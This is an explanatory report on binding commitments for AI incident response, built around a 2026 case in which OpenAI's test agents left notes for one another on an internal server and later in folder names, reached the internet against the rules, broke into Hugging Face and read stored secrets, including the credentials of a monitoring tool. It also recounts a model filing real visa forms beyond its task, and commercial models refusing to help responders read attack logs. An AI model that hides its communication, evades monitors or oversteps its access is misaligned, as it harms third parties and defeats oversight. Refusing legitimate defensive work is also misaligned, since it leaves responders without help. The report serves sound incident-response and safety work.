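# Binding response commitments for AI incidents: hand-off triggers, veto rights and response times

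## What a binding response commitment is

A response commitment is an organisation's advance promise about who will act when something goes wrong, on what signal and how soon. Telephone and computing firms have made such promises to their customers for decades. Companies that build AI systems (developers) and companies that use them (deployers) now need to make them too, because an AI system that can send email, spend money or run code can do damage while the people responsible for it are still working out what is happening. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operator allowed. A near miss is an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have caused one.

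The best-known binding commitment is the service-level agreement (SLA), in which a provider promises a measurable level of service and states the consequence of falling short. In a typical uptime guarantee, a hosting company might promise an online shop that its site will be reachable for 99.9% of every month, and that it will refund a tenth of the monthly fee if it isn't. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the site can be down for up to 43.2 minutes before the company owes a refund. Either side can measure an outage, and both know the refund in advance.

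An SLA for incident response has the same form, but it measures how quickly people react. A supplier might promise that an engineer will confirm receipt of any incident report within 15 minutes, or else the customer pays nothing for that week. If the supplier only tracks its own performance against the 15 minutes, it has a response target, which is a time or quality goal that an organisation measures itself against, with no consequence for missing it. Targets are useful for finding out what a team can manage, but customers cannot rely on them. The industry uses "SLA" for both. For example, *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, advises security teams to hold their post-incident reviews "within SLA" but attaches no penalty to holding them late.

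### Trigger, authority, time limit and consequence

A response commitment has four parts: a trigger that sets it off, the authority to act, a time limit for deciding whether to act, and a consequence for missing that limit. For example, a retailer might use an AI agent that answers complaints and can issue refunds. The agent's supplier signs a commitment that when refunds pass £5,000 in an hour, monitoring software will page the supplier's duty manager. The manager may cut off the agent's access to payments, and must decide whether to do so within ten minutes of the page. If the manager doesn't decide in time, the supplier bears the cost of every refund issued after the ten minutes.

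Without the £5,000 figure, an engineer who sees refunds climbing at two in the morning has to judge whether the pattern is odd enough to wake someone, and could easily put it down to a busy sale. If the duty manager lacks the authority to switch off a system the retailer depends on, they can answer the page in two minutes and then spend an hour looking for someone who has it. Without the ten-minute limit, the manager could wait until morning to investigate and still meet the commitment. If missing the deadline has no consequence, the supplier can apologise and leave the night desk staffed as before.

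### Policy, contract and law

An internal policy binds the staff of one company. Managers can discipline an employee who ignores it, and the company can make it as strict as it likes, including rules for near misses that no law covers. But whoever signed the policy can usually suspend it, and is most tempted to do so during an incident, when stopping a system costs money.

A contract binds the company to another party, which can claim a refund, end the deal or sue if the company breaks its commitment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)* recommend that contracts such as service-level agreements (SLAs) require vendors to tell customers about security incidents within a set time, which depends on the risk. People who are harmed by an incident but are not party to the contract usually cannot enforce it.

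A law binds a company whether or not the company agreed to it, but only for events that fit the law's definitions. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the policy research group GovAI, cites a July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. California officials said the intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

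A government can also make a forceful demand without setting a measurable deadline. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers in October to disclose incidents "immediately". Some days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the disclosure process. "Immediately" doesn't specify how long developers have, or whether the time runs from when an incident occurs, is detected or is confirmed.

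Voluntary guidance binds nobody until a policy, a contract or a law adopts it. Commenting on official advice about crisis communication, Joshua Marpet, a consultant at the security firm Finite State, told Security Magazine, "Unless it's mandated, or someone is paying for it, ain't gonna happen." That is too strong as a rule, since GovAI notes that some of the 2026 escapes did lead to voluntary investigations with concrete lessons, though their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

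### The stages of incident response

Security teams divide incident response into stages. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), has five: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It builds on *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), general cybersecurity advice that Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues wrote for NIST.

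For the refund agent, preparing means listing what it can access, capping what it can spend, writing the trigger, naming the duty manager and rehearsing. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a discussion exercise every quarter, plus practical drills in which teams measure their response times. Detection begins when software or a person notices the refunds climbing. Someone then has to triage, which means deciding whether this is an incident and how serious it is.

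The response stage starts with containment, which means stopping the harm from growing before anyone knows the cause or has fixed it. For agents, the Coalition suggests disabling their tools, so the refund agent could lose its access to payments but keep answering complaints. The Coalition also wants responders to take forensic copies before they contain anything. This helps investigators, but it may take too long for a duty manager who has ten minutes to act. A commitment should therefore state in advance which comes first, or have the system save its records continuously.

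Recovery covers finding the cause, repairing it, testing the repair and gradually returning the agent to work. Reporting means telling the people affected, the authorities and sometimes the public. The order can vary, because a legal reporting deadline can arrive while engineers are still containing the harm.

### Why AI incidents strain the stages

In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for a workshop in May, Robert Saul warned that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their response plans. Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, added that every phase of the traditional incident response cycle needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. Much of the difficulty comes from three properties of AI systems.

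One difference is that an engineer who suspects a fault in an ordinary program can repeat the input and watch the fault recur. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice, even from the same input and instructions. Investigators therefore depend on the raw outputs that the system saved at the time. A trigger that requires someone to reproduce the fault before passing it on may never fire.

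Failures can also look like normal output. In the case that prompted the White House's demand, as Hoefer describes it, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. A monitor that checked only whether the model had completed and sent a form would have counted each filing as a success. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised, so a trigger that required confirmed harm would probably not have fired either. At the NIST workshop, Saul (2026) advised teams to document beforehand "where compromise hides behind 'normal' behavior".

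An AI agent can also act many times before a person responds. If the refund agent issues one refund every two seconds, it issues 300 in the ten minutes that the duty manager has to decide. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that attackers who automate stages of an intrusion with AI agents work at greater speed and scale than in traditional campaigns, though with the same tactics. That evidence concerns attackers' agents, but a company's own agents can also act quickly because they don't need to wait for a person between steps.

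In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports testimony to Congress by Chris Painter, president of METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Painter said that leading developers have so much data to sift that they rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in tests. The federal agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone.

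Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, disputes that AI incidents are so special, arguing that the recent testing failures came from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented, and not from models outsmarting the people in charge of them. This is largely persuasive about prevention, and much of what the agencies recommend is indeed standard security. It is less helpful once a failure has got through, because the person on duty still faces varying outputs, ordinary-looking actions and very little time.

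### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say it may also apply to deployers. They use "super intelligence" (SI), the US government's current term, for what most people call "AI". The guidance groups its ten practices under five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
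|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical limits on agents; 2. Staff and procedures that are ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watching for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gathering, keeping and studying evidence; 6. Curbing unwanted activity and shutting it down |
| Recover | 7. Checking and tightening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Working with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

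Much of practice 1 restricts agents to the access their task requires, keeps them from communicating through unintended channels, and limits their network access to an approved list where possible. For incident response, the agencies want each organisation to write a control policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. They also want mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity after an incident or a near miss. Designers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, which gives some support to Thallam's emphasis on basic security and makes neglecting it riskier.

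Under practice 2, organisations set their own indicators, criteria and severity scores, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report incidents. Johnson adds that the agencies call for "shut down policies" to govern when a model or a test goes offline, and for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks.

The agencies' definitions matter for drafting triggers. They define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits by which an operator defines the task or keeps humans in oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. It need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company. An unauthorised payment counts, and so does an unauthorised message to an outsider. The agencies distinguish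 control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, in which the system is the target rather than the source. A control near-miss is an occurrence that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

A contract that copied this definition would not cover prompt injection. If an attacker hides instructions in a customer's complaint and the refund agent obeys them, the agencies class the agent's actions as instructed, so the trigger would not fire however much money left the account. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, uses "AI incident" in its workshop slides for both unintentional failures and deliberate attacks. This broader use of the term suits a response commitment better because the duty manager has to stop the payments in either case.

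Drafters should also avoid the looser wording in the press statement from the NSA (2026), which describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Read literally, this excludes an agent that gets around its restrictions but affects nothing outside the laboratory, a case the guidance itself includes. The word "significant" also needs to be defined by a number or a list of examples, because the agencies leave a common severity scale to future work.

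### Gaps in roles and authority

More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part in the May workshop. NIST published the findings in November as an internal report, IR 8621, which covers current practice, gaps in preparedness and response, and the roles of the organisations involved. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's announcement, lists "clarifying coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users" as future work. NIST also plans to update its general guidance on incident response and explore new resources for model developers. For now, there is no agreed national standard that a company can cite for the authority part of a commitment.

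The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is more specific about who does what. It includes a sample matrix showing who does each task, who is accountable for it, who must be consulted and who is only informed. An engineer takes the model offline, and the incident commander, who runs the response, is accountable for the decision. Legal and compliance staff are only informed when an incident is declared, but they must be consulted on taking the model offline. The matrix sets no time limit on that consultation, so a lawyer who can't be reached could delay a shutdown as much as one who objects. It also has no row for restarting the model. For recovery, the Coalition asks for "leadership approval" at key stages without saying whose. It offers the matrix as an example to adapt, and its list of lessons includes the need to clarify who has authority to disable a system or return it to an earlier version.

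The problem is greater when two companies share one system. The Coalition makes providers, such as model developers and the firms that host models, responsible for the model's robustness, its safety training and the infrastructure it runs on. It makes their customers responsible for prompts, filtering, compliance monitoring and incident detection. The customer will therefore often be the first to notice a fault that only the provider can repair or roll back. CISA recommends a contract term under which the vendor notifies the customer. A deployer of AI also needs a way to notify a named person at the provider who can act on the problem, and a deadline for that person's answer. Until the answer comes, the deployer can use only its own controls, which is why Saul told the workshop to work out before any incident what a team can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of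 doing nothing would be.

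## How missed hand-offs delayed the response to the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's staff noticed their agents misbehaving in May, June and early July 2026, before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. The leaders who dealt with the trouble in early July did not know what a team of colleagues had seen in May. Most of the evidence about those weeks comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. It gives the times of many events to the minute, so readers can work out how long each step took.

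### From the first sighting to the restart

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). Many tasks allowed no internet access, but agents could install software through an internal server. In May, agents stuck on tasks with missing files began leaving one another notes on that server, and on 26 May some agents used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw agents going online against the rules. OpenAI's report identifies neither the team nor anyone it told. The team had already seen an AI incident, so a response could have started that day.

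On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They saw that agents in the run were using a server to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before, but responders didn't discover this until July.

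Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. While restoring it the next day, responders found an account that no employee had authorised, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The company took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used to gain control. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after OpenAI opened the incident, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the internet again, this time through a previously unknown flaw.

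### Two companies investigate the same attack

The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face production server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised machine to administrator access on several clusters (groups of servers that work together). Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that they spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July.

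It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the Saturday. Both accounts could be right if software flagged the intrusion over the weekend and people took it up on Monday. That is an inference, but it fits one of the changes Hugging Face announced afterwards, which is that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week".

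Hugging Face also lost time when the commercial AI models its staff tried first unexpectedly refused to help them read through more than 17,000 recorded events, because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. The company now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

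When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data had been exposed.

A separate attack by OpenAI's agents on its own research systems finally alerted the company when it set off a monitoring tool at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. While responders investigated, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its systems, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attackers, and said so publicly on 21 July.

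| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sighting to security incident | About 26 May | 5 July | About 40 days |
| June alert to security incident | 27 June | 5 July | 8 days |
| Restart to renewed internet access | 7 July | 8 July, 00:06 | About a day at most |
| First command at Hugging Face to administrator access on several clusters | 11 July, 16:07 | Early on 12 July | Under 13 hours |
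| First command at Hugging Face to OpenAI's alert | 11 July, 16:07 | 19 July, 12:03 | About 8 days |
| OpenAI's alert to first steps to stop the runs | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert to a halt in all training and use of the main model | 19 July | 25 July | 6 days |

The halt on 25 July was not quite complete. OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same model family on 29 July.

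An intrusion at that pace could run its course 14 times in eight days. The delay could also have been longer, because what OpenAI's agents were doing to Hugging Face triggered no alarm at the company. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone on 19 July, the discovery might not have come until Hugging Face traced the server name.

Other accounts give different figures for the delay because they measure between different events. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week afterwards, which is right if counted from the end of the intrusion. The ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline run from the start of the intrusion to OpenAI's public statement. OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the intrusion started. It would therefore have broken a promise to notify a victim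 within a week if the clock started when the intrusion began, only just kept it if the clock started when the intrusion ended, and easily kept it if the clock started with the alert on 19 July.

A few dates also conflict. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a talk OpenAI gave in August to date the company's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July. The later technical report gives 17 July, which is the safer date to use. Hugging Face starts its timeline on 9 July because it includes the agents' earlier break-in at a sandbox on Modal, another cloud service.

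### Which hand-off failed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day as the report, gives the clearest account of what went wrong. A team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders responsible for the incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed or that the agents' communication was important.

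As far as those leaders could tell, they had a hacked server, and they repaired it competently. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board. But OpenAI had trained the main model while the board and the route to the internet were both available, and the repair did not change how the model behaved. By the afternoon of 8 July the agents had a new board, which they made by writing messages in folder names. If the leaders had known that agents in separate runs had been swapping notes and going online since May, they would have had good reason to investigate the agents as well as the server. OpenAI was slow to make that shift. Its September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, says that the company initially understood even the Hugging Face intrusion primarily as a security issue.

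The responders of 27 June had also identified the message board, only eight days before the security incident, and their knowledge did not reach the leaders either. Their case differs from the May team's because the alert did reach people who could assess it, and those people decided to let the run continue. Better communication could have changed that decision only if knowing about May had made the on-call staff more worried.

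### What a written commitment would have changed

A hand-off trigger is a condition set in advance that obliges a team to pass an incident to a named person. If OpenAI had written one covering any forbidden internet access by an agent, it would have applied to what the May team saw, about 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The named person would then have known about the May incident when the June alert arrived, and about both when the server failed in July. A hand-off that took a week would still have been in time in May or June, but on 11 July the agents moved too quickly for even a one-day hand-off to do much good.

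A condition for resuming the evaluations would have helped only if OpenAI had worded it well. OpenAI could have met a condition that the known route to the internet be closed, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. The evaluations would then have restarted on schedule, and the agents would have found the new flaw. A better condition would have required either an explanation of why the agents were communicating or monitoring that could catch them doing it again.

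OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make the software better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Still, the agents discussed their plans openly enough that a weaker monitor might well have caught something.

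No response commitment would have removed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's server or Hugging Face's systems, or undone the training, in which OpenAI found that models were sometimes rewarded for exploiting their surroundings. A trigger also works only if somebody notices the event it describes, and nobody at OpenAI did from 8 to 19 July. Unless the commitment had required a stop, the named person might have made the same judgement as the on-call staff in June.

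### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it is adding to its incident response plan clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. The planned triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, so they would cover what the May team saw. OpenAI is also building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company.

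OpenAI's most specific change concerns the monitoring of models' reasoning, which it now requires for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. GPT-5.6 Sol is the released model that played a smaller part in the intrusion. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

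If the same limits had applied to the security alert on 19 July, responders would have paused the runs by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. The rule also assigns the burden of proof better than in June, when the run continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. But OpenAI announced no consequence for missing either limit, so for now both are only targets. In August it was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

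### What critics made of the response

In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams, a faculty member at the security research firm, says that in the days after 5 July OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the server but did not add monitoring to catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI's own account supports the complaint, though whether the company was legally negligent is for a court to decide. The account lists blocked paths, removed credentials and tighter limits on requests as the fixes for 5 and 6 July, and does not mention extra monitoring. IANS recommends setting thresholds for when unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, then isolating the agent and investigating before anyone restores its access.

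OpenAI concedes part of this, but its accounts differ. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have".

Other critics object to how little OpenAI has revealed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the models' reasoning word for word, and none of the employees' reasoning either. The employees' reasoning matters more for studying the response. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice on 27 June to let the run continue, so an outsider can't tell whether the staff on call misread the danger, lacked the authority to stop the run or followed a rule that allowed it. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked of agents and what the agents did,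 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Those records would be useful, but they would not explain the June decision.

The outside review also did not settle whether the May sighting reached the leaders in July. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied what the agents did and why. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says the period began on 26 June, but agrees that most of the work concerned that one week and that the earlier episodes in training were out of scope. On either account, the claim that the leaders never heard of the May sighting rests on OpenAI's word. State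 investigators may be able to check it, whether or not any law required OpenAI to report the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

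## Writing the triggers that send an incident to a person

A one-sentence trigger could have covered what OpenAI's team saw in May: "If an agent reaches the internet during a task that forbids it, whoever notices must tell the head of security the same day." That sentence is easy to write after the incident, but a drafter can use the following steps to write one beforehand.

1. List the events that somebody must hear about, starting from what the system can reach, such as money, messages, records and passwords.
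2. For each event, choose a sign that software or a person can observe.
3. Set a threshold, meaning how much of the sign is enough.
4. Assign a severity, so that the recipient knows how urgent the matter is.
5. Name the recipient.

### Testable conditions

If the contract for the refund agent tells staff to report "serious misbehaviour", two engineers could read the same log and disagree about whether a £300 refund on a £30 order is serious, or is misbehaviour at all, since a manager might have approved it as compensation. The trigger "the agent has refunded more than the customer paid" leaves much less to argue about, because an engineer only has to compare two numbers. To check a draft trigger, the company can give it and a week of logs to two people who didn't write it and see whether they pick out the same events.

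Legal wording often fails this check. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the EU AI Act, where a serious incident can be an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Before an engineer on night duty could apply that definition, someone would have to list the obligations, decide what breaches each one and work out how a breach would look in the logs. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable stand-ins in advance, but warn that a company relying only on numbers may overlook incidents with legal consequences.

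The person responsible also has to be able to see the sign. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that a developer is unlikely to see the harm that follows when its model gives weapons advice or when thieves copy the model. The developer's trigger therefore has to be based on the advice or the theft. With the refund agent, the supplier sees the payment requests and the retailer sees the complaints, so each company needs its own triggers.

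Here is a possible set for the refund agent, with invented figures and one trigger of each main kind.

| Kind | Event | Sign and threshold | Severity | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | The agent uses access that nobody gave it | One use of a password outside its approved list | Critical | Supplier's duty manager |
| Severity-based | The agent pays out far too much | Refunds above £5,000 in an hour | High | Supplier's duty manager |
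| Pattern-based | One fault causes many small losses | Two overpayments with the same apparent cause in six months | Medium | Supplier's head of engineering |
| Near-miss | A large wrong refund almost goes out | The bank rejects a refund above £1,000 that the agent approved | Medium | Retailer's payments manager |
| Tolerance-based | The usual error rate climbs | Eight wrong refunds in a day, when two is normal | Medium | Retailer's payments manager |

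### Triggers that don't wait for harm

An unconditional trigger applies whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. The best-known precedent comes from public health, where the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* sets out when countries must notify WHO of an outbreak. Four diseases require notification in all circumstances, even for a single case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. WHO tells countries to report these cases immediately.

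Most other events require judgement. *Global Public Health Security* explains that a country must report an event if it meets at least two of four conditions: its impact on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could well spread abroad, or it is likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions. A health official who finds one case of smallpox can skip this test. The shortcut works because the list of such diseases is short and a laboratory can identify each one. WHO still publishes definitions of what counts as a case.

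Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list for AI. They would escalate at once if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has copied a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and nobody has confirmed containment, or if a developer can't confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. They argue against waiting for harm in these cases because there is little time to intervene, the harm is likely to be severe and perhaps irreversible, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

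Their conditions are less clear-cut than a smallpox test. The condition about copied weights applies only to models that would give "a significant uplift in misuse risk", which people could dispute for hours. A developer can settle the dispute in advance by listing the models that the condition covers. The condition about control also sets too high a threshold for use inside a company. When OpenAI's team saw agents online in May, the company could still have stopped them, so the condition probably would not have applied. A company's own list should start with smaller breaches, such as forbidden internet access.

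The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that works on AI governance, lists as contested whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive. An early trigger will sometimes alert people when nothing is wrong. But if the trigger only requires someone to look, a false alarm does far less harm than an unnecessary shutdown, so even people who oppose early shutdowns have good reason to accept early hand-offs.

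### Numerical thresholds in EU finance

Severity-based triggers depend on how much harm has occurred. Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have used a detailed set since January 2025, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds at which a computer incident becomes "major" and the firm must report it. The incident must affect a critical service and normally has to pass at least two of these six thresholds.

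| Criterion | Threshold, in outline |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Over 10% of the service's clients, over 100,000 clients, or over 10% of a normal day's transactions |
| Duration | Over 24 hours in all, or over two hours' downtime for a critical service |
| Geography | Effects in two or more EU countries |
| Data | Damage to data that hurts the firm's business aims or its ability to meet regulations |
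| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients |
| Cost | Over €100,000 |

Suppose a fault shuts 6,000 customers out of a bank's payment app for three hours. The outage passes the two-hour limit at any bank. If the app has 50,000 users, the fault has also affected 12% of them, which makes the incident major. For an app with three million users, the share is only 0.2%, and the bank need not report the incident unless it passes another threshold. Firms that can't count the affected clients must estimate the number from comparable periods, so a team can't wait for an exact figure before deciding.

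DORA also has an unconditional trigger. A successful, malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses is a major incident by itself, even if nobody yet knows what the intruder took. A drafter who borrows this rule for AI should delete "malicious". Otherwise staff may spend the first hour debating whether an agent that broke in without being told to meant harm.

The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the three European Supervisory Authorities for finance, gives the first year's results. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm covered by DORA. Most qualified as major under the thresholds for duration and for clients and transactions. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any.

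Firms may have kept the harm small by detecting and containing incidents quickly, as the ESAs suggest, but the thresholds would produce many small cases even without good containment, because 10% of a small firm's clients can be a few hundred people. We also can't tell from the figures how many serious incidents the thresholds missed, since firms report only what crosses them. Numerical thresholds did not guarantee consistent reporting either, as one firm applied the criteria differently from the others for much of the year and pushed up the total for its whole sector.

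### Small incidents with a shared cause

A pattern-based trigger counts related incidents together. Under DORA, incidents that are individually too small to report become one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly pass the thresholds. Because the shared cause only has to be apparent, staff can connect two incidents before either investigation is finished. Most firms must check for such groups every month.

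Gomez and colleagues suggest shorter periods for AI. They would count incidents together if they occurred within about 30 days and shared a technical cause, such as the same model or server. The period would be about 60 days for incidents in similar settings, such as companion chatbots, and about 90 days when different models show the same behaviour.

Thirty days seems too short a window for linking incidents, because the two sightings of the agents' message board at OpenAI came about 32 days apart. A strict 30-day rule would have missed the link, which DORA's six-month window would have caught. A company that already keeps its own incident log loses little by searching further back. It should also search whenever someone records a new incident, because a monthly check is slow for agents that can take over a network in hours.

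Gomez and colleagues had the same difficulty when they applied their rule to a series of Russian influence operations. If one operation came to light too long after the last, the chain broke, and the rule had no way to resume it. They also note that a single company can reliably match only technical causes. Spotting the same behaviour in several companies' models would require a central body with access to all their incident reports.

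### Near misses

In January 2026, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They could read about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords, and some of the agents had permission to handle money. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from the researchers. Gomez and colleagues scored the incident at 2 or 3 on a five-level scale based on confirmed harm, but it could have been a 4 or 5 if criminals had got in first.

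A near-miss trigger sends near misses to someone who can fix the weakness while that is still easy. Gomez and colleagues found precedents in aviation, industrial safety and banking, but no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses as such. Contracts and internal policies can add that requirement.

It is hard to decide which events should trigger a report. If the refund agent's spending cap blocks a £2,000 refund, the cap has worked, and reporting every such case would give the payments manager too many reports to handle. If the cap fails and the bank happens to reject the payment, the retailer was lucky. Gomez and colleagues recognise this difference but leave open how to classify such cases. A workable rule is to report an event when every control the company itself operates has failed, or when only one was left.

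### Changes in a continuing harm

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. According to OpenAI figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or over half a million people, showed signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger that fires whenever this harm exists would fire constantly, and people would learn to ignore it. Without that trigger, though, nobody would have to react if the figure doubled.

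Banks face a similar problem with fraud, which never falls to zero, so they track losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues want AI companies to do the same by agreeing on categories of harm, then measuring them continuously, and only then setting limits. The companies can't currently compare their figures. OpenAI counts users with signs of illness, whereas Anthropic measures "disempowerment", such as a chatbot distorting a user's sense of reality, and found severe potential for it in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

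Within one company a tolerance is easier to set. Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 refunds a day and normally gets two wrong. If errors occur independently, chance alone will produce six or more on about one day in 60, but eight or more only about once in two and a half years. A daily limit of eight therefore gives few false alarms, but it is slow to catch a moderate decline. An agent whose error rate has doubled to four a day will reach eight on only about one day in 20. A second limit on the weekly total would usually catch the change much sooner. The contract should also fix the baseline, because a supplier that recalculates "normal" every month can let errors rise indefinitely without crossing either limit.

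Public reports are a poor basis for such limits. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues tried to identify phases in self-driving car incidents from a public database, and compared the result with reports that companies must file in California. The two agreed barely more often than chance, scoring 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Public counts rise with media attention and the number of cars on the road, as well as with danger. A company should instead count errors in its own logs and divide by the amount of use.

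### A trial on ten real incidents

Gomez and colleagues combined most of these ideas in one framework and tried it on real cases. They wanted to know when an incident needs an international response, which is a higher threshold than a company would set for alerting its duty manager. They narrowed 27 candidate criteria to eight, which an assessor applies in order.

1. Was AI a cause? If it clearly wasn't, discard the incident.
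2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military systems, for example.
3. Does one of the immediate conditions apply (weapons help, stolen weights or loss of control)? If so, escalate.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If so, assess the combined harm.
5. Has there been harm in a recognised category, at level 4 or 5 of the five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Does harm that has crossed or is crossing borders need international coordination? If so, escalate. Some less serious cases get an alert.
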